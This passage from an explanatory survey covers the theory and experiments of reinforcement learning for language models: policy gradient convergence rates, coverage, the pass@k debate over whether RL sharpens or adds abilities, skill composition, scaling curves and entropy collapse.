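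Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how fast this happens. In the simplest case, with one position and one best action, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has had so far. If c is 0.001, this limit takes 50 million steps to fall to 0.1.

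Both results assume exact gradients, which average over every possible episode, while real training estimates the gradient from a handful of attempts. They also assume that training starts from every position at least some of the time. Mei and colleagues show that gradient ascent can otherwise settle on a policy that is not the best. The table must also be small enough to store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering only texts of ten tokens would need 10⁵⁰ rows. A language model instead uses the same weights for all texts, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. They are still useful because any slowness they reveal occurs even under ideal conditions.

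### An example with one weight

Suppose an agent has one task and one weight θ, and succeeds with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so expected reward is p. The gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which at p = 0.25 is the 0.1875 from the earlier example of REINFORCE. Gradient ascent changes θ at this rate, and each unit of change in θ changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). Therefore:

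dp/dt = (p(1 − p))²

When p is small, this is roughly p², so halving the success rate makes learning four times slower. Solving the equation for the time it takes to get from p₀ to 50% gives:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The first term dominates for small p₀. Escape takes about 1,000 units of time from p₀ = 0.001 and about 1,000,000 from p₀ = 0.000001. From p₀ = 0.001, the success rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.2% in the first 500 units. Anyone watching this plateau might conclude that the agent had reached its ceiling, but once the agent reached 50%, it would need only 13 more units to reach 90%.

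If the best action starts with a small probability, the agent can also move towards a worse action first. Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards the action worth 0.9 and takes more than 7,000 steps to escape. An agent with a decent but imperfect strategy could likewise stay with it for so long that training looks finished.

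One remedy is to reward the policy for keeping its entropy high. Mei and colleagues prove that this makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a policy that isn't the best one. With two actions worth 1 and 0, an agent trained with an entropy bonus of strength 1 ends up choosing the better action only 73% of the time. With strength 0.1, it does so 99.995% of the time. The bonus therefore has to shrink during training for the agent to reach the best policy.

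### Convergence can take exponential time

The delays become far worse when success depends on a chain of decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions in each position. They gave the method exact gradients, equal starting probabilities for all actions and starting positions spread evenly over the whole problem. Even so, the number of steps it takes to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least:

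(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of positions, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds when γ is above 0.96 and |S| is large enough. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of future actions that matter.

The key positions form a chain, and the time each one takes is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the position two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one position takes 10⁴ steps, the positions two, four and six places later take at least about 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹³·⁵. While the agent still plays badly further along the chain, the action that leads there looks unattractive, so training lowers its probability. By the time the action becomes worthwhile, its probability is tiny, and the agent escapes slowly, as in the one-weight example.

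This problem rules out any general guarantee that plain policy gradients reach a good policy in a reasonable time. But Li and colleagues built it to be hard, so it doesn't show that language-model training is typically this slow.

Other update rules do better. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients, the number of steps it takes has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of positions, and Li and colleagues think this helps explain why TRPO and PPO work well. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also helps with rare successes. For the one-weight example, these are the times to reach 50%:

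| Exact update to θ | From p₀ = 0.001 | From p₀ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1,013 | 1,000,027 |
| Gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward | 63 | 2,000 |
| Natural gradient | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The time units depend on the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between the two columns. When the starting probability is 1,000 times smaller, escape takes about 1,000 times as long with the plain gradient, 32 times as long with the division and only twice as long with the natural gradient.

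These advantages rely on exact gradients. An agent that learns from sampled attempts has to succeed before it can learn from success. Whichever update it uses, its first success takes 1,000 attempts on average when p₀ = 0.001, and a million when p₀ is one in a million. In the second case, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts would provide any learning signal.

### The deadly triad

Training also depends on estimates of how well the agent is likely to do, and these estimates can grow without limit even when the true values are small. This can happen when a method combines value bootstrapping (updating one prediction from another), function approximation (using the same weights to make predictions for many positions), and off-policy data (data from a different policy than the one being evaluated). Reinforcement-learning researchers call this combination the deadly triad.

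Suppose position X always leads to position Y, the episode then ends, and neither position earns a reward, so the true value of both is zero. A model with a single weight w predicts a value of w for X and 2w for Y. Bootstrapping moves the prediction for X towards γ times the prediction for Y, which is 1.8w if γ = 0.9. This raises w, which also raises the prediction for Y, so the target moves further away. With a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update, from 1 to about 2,200 after 100 updates.

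Removing any one of the ingredients stops the growth in this example. If the training data came from the agent's own complete episodes, they would include what happens after Y, and the updates there would lower w five times as strongly as the updates at X raise it. If X and Y had separate weights, raising one prediction would not affect the other. If the method used final results instead of predictions, both values would shrink to zero.

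GRPO uses function approximation, since the policy is a neural network. Its data are often slightly off-policy, because software may make several updates from one batch of attempts, and the policy changes with each update. But GRPO takes its baseline from finished attempts, so it has no value bootstrapping and this particular feedback loop cannot occur. PPO with a value network can have all three ingredients, though its data are usually only slightly off-policy.

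Avoiding the triad does not guarantee stable training. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that function approximation can make training oscillate or converge to a poor policy, sometimes the worst one. It adds that the guarantees behind mainstream algorithms hold only in tabular or near-tabular settings.

### RL-STaR

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory that addresses language-model self-training more directly. It analyses a simplified version of the Self-Taught Reasoner method (STaR), in which a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, trains on those and repeats. In the simplified version, every problem takes N steps and each step has M possible results. The paper writes the model's accuracy at a step as (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M, so δ = 0 means random guessing and δ = 1 means perfect accuracy.

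If the model starts better than chance at every step, its accuracy rises in every round and converges to 100%. This also holds if it is at chance on exactly one step and better than chance on the others, because the final answer then provides enough information about that step. If it is at chance on two or more steps, training changes nothing, because a right final answer then gives no information about which steps were right.

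Suppose a problem has three steps with 64 possible results each, and δ starts at 0.1, which corresponds to 11% accuracy per step. By Chang and colleagues' formula, δ rises to 0.16, 0.36, 0.85 and 0.999 in four rounds. With ten steps and the same starting accuracy, δ takes more than a million rounds to double. About one attempt in 64 still ends with the right answer, but nearly all of these are lucky guesses that include mistakes in earlier steps, so training on them teaches the model almost nothing. Training is certain to converge in both cases, but it converges in a practical amount of time only on the shorter problem.

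The theorem assumes unlimited samples, a model that exactly reproduces the statistics of its training data, and steps that each depend only on the result of the previous one. The last assumption may not hold for real language models, because they can read everything they have written so far. Chang and colleagues show that, without it, the model can learn to reach the right answer from a wrong intermediate step. The faulty reasoning then passes the check in every round and never disappears. They argue that real models mostly rely on recent steps, which would make the assumption approximately true.

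Experiments tested the theory on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini with small tasks, such as converting numbers to binary. To match the theory's assumptions, the experiments reset the models' weights, trained the models on deliberately noisy examples and limited what they could read at each step. Success rates roughly followed the predictions, though the models learned faster than the theory allows, by amounts that varied a lot between tasks.

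As predicted, GPT-2 did not approach perfect performance when it started at chance on two steps, but its success rate still rose. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the model exaggerating whatever was most common in its training data. The verifier provided no information about the steps that improved, so they improved only because the model already favoured the right results. If it had favoured wrong ones, the same process would presumably have made it worse.

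### Why coverage determines the cost

Coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to correct answers, explains much of the slowness in these examples. Kakade and Langford's paper contains an early version of this idea. Its bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one includes the ratio of how often the best policy reaches a position to how often the trained policy does. If the best policy relies on positions that the trained agent almost never reaches, the bound is too loose to be useful.

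Kakade and Langford's simplest example is a chain of 50 positions with the goal at one end. Two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal, so an agent acting at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach it. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. They propose starting training from a wide range of positions, perhaps chosen using prior knowledge of where a good policy would go. Pretraining on human text plausibly gives a language model some of this knowledge, since it makes the model more likely from the beginning to take the steps a competent person would.

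*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) concludes that, for a simplified class of language models, coverage is necessary for computationally efficient exploration. It also distinguishes coverage of whole answers from coverage of single tokens. If a correct answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole answer about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it would need about 10³⁰ attempts, even though each token is easy to find on its own. Under further assumptions, exploring over several turns can make the required computation depend on coverage of tokens instead of whole answers.

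Experiments on real models show a similar dependence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that were first made more or less likely to produce a particular string, then trained with a reward for producing it. Models without coverage of the string, including an unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, learned nothing. The same happened on reasoning tasks when the full chain of reasoning was unlikely at the start.

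This kind of failure doesn't necessarily mean the model can't learn the answer. A softmax policy gives every string some probability, so enough attempts would eventually find it, but the number needed could be far more than is practical. Easier tasks or partial credit can greatly reduce that number. If a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If a verifier checked each step and the agent could retry just the step it failed, finishing the task would take about 100 single-step attempts.

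## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or sharpen existing ones?

An agent can learn from a correct answer only after producing one. Reinforcement learning might therefore only turn a model's occasional successes into frequent ones, which researchers call sharpening. If so, the model's abilities before training might limit what it can learn, however long it trains. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each task before and after training, then checking whether the trained version solves any tasks the original could not.

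### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves task A with probability 0.9 and task B with probability 0.01 on each attempt. After training, it always solves A and never solves B. Average pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 0.455 to 0.50. But with 256 attempts at each task, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 0.96, while the trained model's is still 0.50. The base model is already slightly ahead at two attempts.

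Losing task B matters for repeated training because later training steps learn from rare successes. Once the agent's success rate on B reaches zero, further training no longer changes the agent, and half its tasks remain unsolved. This could easily happen by accident. At a 1% success rate, most groups of attempts at B contain no successes and provide no training signal, so most changes to the weights come from other tasks and may lower the probability of solving B as a side effect.

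Nobody knows p for a real task, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of possible sets of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

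*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other teams had trained using verifiers. The mathematics tests used LLaMA-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the hardest.

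The trained models were ahead with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Results were similar on coding problems and on mathematics problems with images.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, another trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, and failed to solve four that its base model had.

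Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and followed it over 450 training steps. On 821 competition problems outside the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. By step 150, pass@1 had already reached 25.1% and pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, so most of the loss came after most of the improvement. When they tried six algorithms, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, slightly above the base model's level for some of them.

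A model can get AIME problems right by guessing. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had a valid solution to five of the six problems where they could judge validity, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore inflates the scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain why the base model catches up. It also can't explain the coding results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

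Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning draws on reasoning the base model already has. They suggest that pretraining both helps and limits the search for good answers. Without pretraining, a model could never find them among so many possible outputs. But most outputs unlike the pretrained model's usual ones are nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps the model close to what it already does. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, doesn't have this restriction. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested.

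### Counting gains and losses separately

Average scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves, since it may start solving some and stop solving others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared trained models with their base models question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in their main comparisons. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had gone through an unusually long training run. It and its base model both solved 2,388 questions, the trained model alone solved 48, the base model alone solved 175, and neither solved 793.

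Some differences would appear even between two copies of the same model. If each copy solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 4,096 attempts, so almost half the time only one of the two copies will solve it. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far from even. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons, though some gaps were small enough to be chance, such as 16 gains and 23 losses for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

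Training doesn't have to reduce coverage. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one base model on the same mathematics problems, either with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, or with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned version scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO version 55.2%. This fits the distillation result, since worked solutions can contain reasoning that the model would rarely produce itself.

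### Longer training and more attempts

Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method developed at Nvidia. Researchers there used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. During training, they periodically replaced the reference model, which is used to limit how far the trained model drifts.

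The question-by-question counts partly support ProRL. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring the vertices of a graph so that no neighbours match, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 questions it gained, 39 were outside mathematics. It therefore seems to have acquired some new abilities, at least by any practical test, but it lost access to more solutions than it gained. (The two sides of this debate overlap. Six of the eight people who wrote *The Invisible Leash?* also worked on BroRL, ProRL's successor.)

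ProRL's scores levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the plateau came partly from making only 16 attempts per task. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of correct answers it has sampled, it can lower the probability of correct answers it hasn't. If an answer has a probability of 1%, 16 attempts will miss it 85% of the time, but 512 attempts will miss it only 0.6% of the time.

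Researchers took the model from ProRL's plateau and continued training it with 512 attempts per task. Its score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 in mathematics, from 52.0 to 54.2 in coding and from 61.3 to 63.1 on puzzles. When they continued with 16 attempts instead, the scores after 134 hours were 62.0, 52.7 and 61.5. With equal computing time, the larger number of attempts improved pass@1 by an average of only a third of a percentage point. The difference was statistically clear because it was measured over more than 10,000 results on individual problems.

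BroRL shows that a plateau can come from the training settings rather than the model. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, since sharpening would also improve pass@1. If a model finds the correct answer only once in ten thousand attempts, even 512 attempts will miss it 95% of the time, which may be why some benchmarks didn't improve under either setting.

### Tasks the base model never solves

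A stronger test uses tasks that the base model always fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building machines that sort robots by reading coloured tapes. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

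Sun and colleagues first trained a model with a pass/fail reward, but it didn't learn because every attempt earned zero. They then gave partial credit for each test case passed, which helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. Finally, they took a model from the partial-credit stage and trained it with the pass/fail reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The final model solved the whole test set.

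The 12,800 failures suggest that the base model's average success rate was below about one in 4,000, but they don't prove that it could never succeed. The result still shows that training can take a model from no observed successes to complete mastery of a type of problem, including examples it never trained on. Partial credit was essential, as the theory of coverage would predict, and it was available because people had written test cases that measured partial progress.

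### Why the results differ

The results look less contradictory when set out by task:

| Task | Solved with one attempt, before → after training | Solved with many attempts, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% (256 attempts) |
| Hard graph colouring (Wu and colleagues) | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Counting animals' legs (Wu and colleagues) | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 attempts) |
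| Manufactoria puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | 0% → about 100% | 0% → 100% (128 attempts) |

The results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If a base model can already solve nearly everything given enough attempts, pass@k has little room to rise but can still fall. This was true of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, where the base model that Yue and colleagues trained had a pass@256 of 96.2%. Averages over mixed benchmarks can therefore make all training look like sharpening, even if the model learned something new on the hardest tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "reranking illusion" in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

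Training length also matters. Longer training seems to help when the agent is still searching for a solution and to hurt when it keeps practising what it already does well. A Manufactoria run that stopped after 400 pass/fail steps would have looked like a failure. On ordinary mathematics problems, however, more training made pass@256 worse, and ProRL still lost more questions than it gained after a much longer run.

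The rest of the disagreement is largely about what counts as being able to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts will probably fail a test that allows 128 attempts and pass one that allows 8,192. Any claim about whether training added an ability therefore needs to include the number of attempts allowed.

### Does sharpening imply a limit?

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened existing abilities, the agent could still move well beyond the base model's level. A softmax policy gives every answer some probability, so every answer is trivially "already in" the base model. The same was true of the random network that AlphaGo Zero started from. A player choosing at random among 200 moves each turn would find the best move 100 times in a row about once in 10²³⁰ games. AlphaGo Zero never needed such a game to happen by chance, because it improved a little at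 a time.

The success of repeated training therefore depends less on whether the base model could ever produce the final answer than on whether a path leads there through steps that are each likely enough to find. AlphaProof seems to have found such a path in mathematics. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change the result.

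Sharpening can also be very useful in practice. Raising a one-in-a-million success rate to near certainty cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about a million. Pass@k misses part of this gain because it counts a correct attempt even if nobody could identify it. When no verifier is available at the time of use, one right answer among a million wrong ones is useless, so a model that is nearly always right is much better.

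Sharpening existing skills may also amount to adding a new ability when a task requires several of them together. If a task requires five skills that each work 5% of the time, the base model will succeed about once in 3.2 million attempts. If training raises each skill to 95%, the model should succeed at the whole task 77% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model with all five skills can combine them.

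### Do skills combine?

Yuan and colleagues tested this assumption with 25 functions that change a string of text, for instance by removing repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16" and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one did. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model either on single functions or on pairs, where one function's output is the other's input. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement-learning stage.

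The model trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. Its accuracy on chains of three was close to zero, when it should have been about 73% if the model could automatically combine the functions it had learned. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, though the model had not trained on chains that long. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kind of pairs barely helped with longer chains. So reinforcement learning taught the model something general about combining functions, but only when the training tasks required it.

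This may explain a more pessimistic result in *OMEGA* (2025). Models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed at problems that needed two of them together, which the training had excluded. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that practising single skills may not be enough, but that practising combined tasks also improves the single skills.

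*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea by joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Training on joined pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The gains therefore extend beyond artificial string functions. Joining problems is also an easy way to make harder tasks out of old ones.

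Models don't always learn to combine skills from reinforcement learning alone. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on arithmetic problems in which each part used the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. Yuan and colleagues' model needed no such examples, perhaps because it was trained on problems combining two skills, which it could already solve some of the time. Starting with three to five parts may have given the model in *Select and Improve* too few successes to learn from.

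Some combinations are also harder than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and new arrangements of the calculation. They first mastered calculations that split evenly into parts, and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

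### Larger models, agents and work without verifiers

The largest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading commercial models, which are probably much larger. Larger models may lose less of their base model's ability. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter models failed after training on 6% or 7% of the questions that their base model could solve, compared with 2% or 3% for the 7-billion-parameter models and about 1% for those with 14 billion. The models were also trained differently, so size may not be the cause.

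*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), which draws on experiments with one or a few graphics cards, includes a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". In the agent experiments, Verma's 14-billion-parameter model could not learn to fix bugs that require work across a whole software project, even once training was stable, so Verma turned to distillation from a stronger model. Poor coverage would produce this result, but such small experiments can't show what an agent with a better starting model would learn.

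To become generally superhuman, an agent would also have to improve at work that no verifier can check, such as giving strategic advice. Yuan and colleagues found that training a model on pairs of string functions raised its success on three-step Countdown problems to 35%, although it had never practised combining steps in Countdown. The model did need to know Countdown's basic skills already. Training on mathematics and code might similarly teach an agent to break down and combine steps in law or management, if pretraining had taught it the basics of those fields.

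But Countdown answers are as easy to check as string functions, so this experiment doesn't show that gains carry over to work that can't be checked. Wu and colleagues also tested their models on factual, scientific, coding and other non-mathematical questions, but those have checkable answers too. Even on these, ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost correct answers to 113 questions and gained correct answers to 39.

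Transfer was weakest when a task needed a different approach. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The models handled some harder versions and new combinations, but did much worse on special cases such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. If models fail at mathematics problems that need a new strategy, training on mathematics and code alone seems unlikely to produce expert judgement in very different fields.

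## What happens to gains and stability over long training runs?

Most of the training runs compared so far lasted from a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and longer runs might have ended differently. In ProRL, for instance, performance rose again after a plateau. Predicting a run's final performance from its early steps would help distinguish a temporary plateau from a lasting limit.

### ScaleRL

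Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do this in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which they held back for testing. Every 100 steps, they measured the average success rate on the held-back problems. They then fitted this curve to the results:

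R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1. The success rate is 0.40 at C_mid, 0.56 at 9 times that compute and 0.596 at 99 times. The first half of the gain takes C_mid, the next 40% takes another 8 times C_mid, and the next 9% takes another 90 times C_mid. A larger B makes the curve approach the same ceiling with less compute. With B = 2, for example, the success rate is 0.595 at 9 times C_mid.

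Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained a model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours (7,400 steps). A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Neither run collapsed, so training with a verifier can continue this long without breaking down.

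The prediction's reliability depends on how much of the curve researchers have observed. Suppose they stop the run in the example at half of C_mid. A different curve, with a ceiling of 1.0, B = 0.89 and a midpoint of 3 times C_mid, stays within 0.2 percentage points of the first between 0.1 and 0.5 times C_mid, too close for any realistic experiment to tell them apart. But at 9 times C_mid, the first curve gives 56% and the second gives 78%. Khatri and colleagues mostly fitted the first half of each run and predicted the second half, which is a much safer extrapolation. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in A.

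### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also changed their basic recipe, which resembled GRPO, one piece at a time, then varied the size of the training run:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No improvement |
| A different loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO's) | Much higher | Faster |
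| Sampling new attempts continuously while training goes on | Similar | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising the advantage | Similar | Similar |
| Longer answers, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model with a sixth of the compute |

When a token's probability has changed a lot since the model wrote it, DAPO's loss function can drop the token from the update, while CISPO's keeps it and caps its weight.

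Khatri and colleagues got a different result when they started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and removed one piece at a time. Most of these runs reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Even the change in arithmetic hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout. Several of the pieces probably guard against the same problems, so removing any one of them does little harm.

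A fitted ceiling therefore applies to one combination of model, tasks and training method. Someone who had tried only the basic recipe might have fitted a ceiling of 0.52 and concluded that the model could do no better, although more precise arithmetic in a single layer would have raised it to 0.61. In the notation used earlier, A depends on F and the starting weights, and each change in the table replaces F. This doesn't prove that a new recipe can always raise the ceiling again. The success rate also covers only problems similar to those in training, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work.

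### Running out of entropy

Gains may plateau because the model stops exploring. The entropy of its choice between tokens is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 if one of them has a 99% probability. At zero entropy, the model always writes the same thing, so every attempt at a task gets the same score and the model learns nothing more.

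Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training when nobody intervened, and that performance followed a simple formula:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between, so it is 2 when the model chooses evenly between two tokens. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, performance is 0.40 at H = 0.69 and 0.494 at H = 0.056. On this account, performance improves only as entropy falls, and the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a, or 0.5, when entropy reaches zero.

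Entropy falls because of which tokens the training rewards. Making a likely token still likelier narrows the policy, while making a rare one likelier spreads it out. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the tokens with high advantages were mostly ones the model already favoured. They tried two remedies that restrict the updates on the tokens most responsible. One, Clip-Cov, holds back updates to some of those tokens, and the other, KL-Cov, penalises changes to them. They compared both with GRPO and with Clip-Higher, DAPO's method of letting rare tokens gain more probability in one update. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, from verl's *Recipe* (2025), their page in the documentation of a training library:

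| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

With the larger model, KL-Cov beat plain GRPO by 6.4 points, so the model can exceed the ceiling that the formula predicts for a run without intervention.

Some of the entropy loss may come from the limits on how much an update can change a token's probability, rather than from learning. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training with random rewards, where there is nothing to learn. The usual upper limit still lowers entropy, while the lower limit raises it.

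Keeping entropy high isn't a reliable remedy either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it exploded, since an agent that acts too randomly rarely produces an attempt worth learning from. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), Clip-Higher kept entropy from collapsing in an 8-billion-parameter model, but performance still stalled later. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71% on MATH500. Low entropy is a useful warning sign, but entropy alone doesn't determine how good a model is or can become.

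### Four other causes of trouble

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the group provides no learning signal, and such groups become more common as an agent masters its tasks. ScaleRL leaves them out of the update and permanently drops any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the performance ceiling when Khatri and colleagues added them to the basic recipe.

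A group of attempts that gives no training signal is a worse problem when every attempt has failed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov that scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt then failed, which left little training signal, and the score stayed near zero for the rest of the run. A collapse can therefore leave the agent close to a fixed point, where further training barely changes it.

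Software can also cause problems, because developers usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and update the weights with another. The two can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. If the first program gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the second gives it 0.012, the algorithm treats the difference as a 20% change in the policy, although the weights are the same. The more precise arithmetic in Khatri and colleagues' study reduced this mismatch, which shows how much a small numerical error can harm a long run.

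Training data can also be out of date. Developers keep chips busy by letting the model generate new attempts while its weights are changing, so some attempts come from an older policy. These can skew the update because policy gradients are designed for attempts produced by the current policy. Khatri and colleagues got the best results by letting training run up to eight steps ahead of the software that generates attempts. A moderate delay therefore seems harmless, at least in a training method that corrects for it.

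Training on one kind of task can damage other skills. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but not every other skill.

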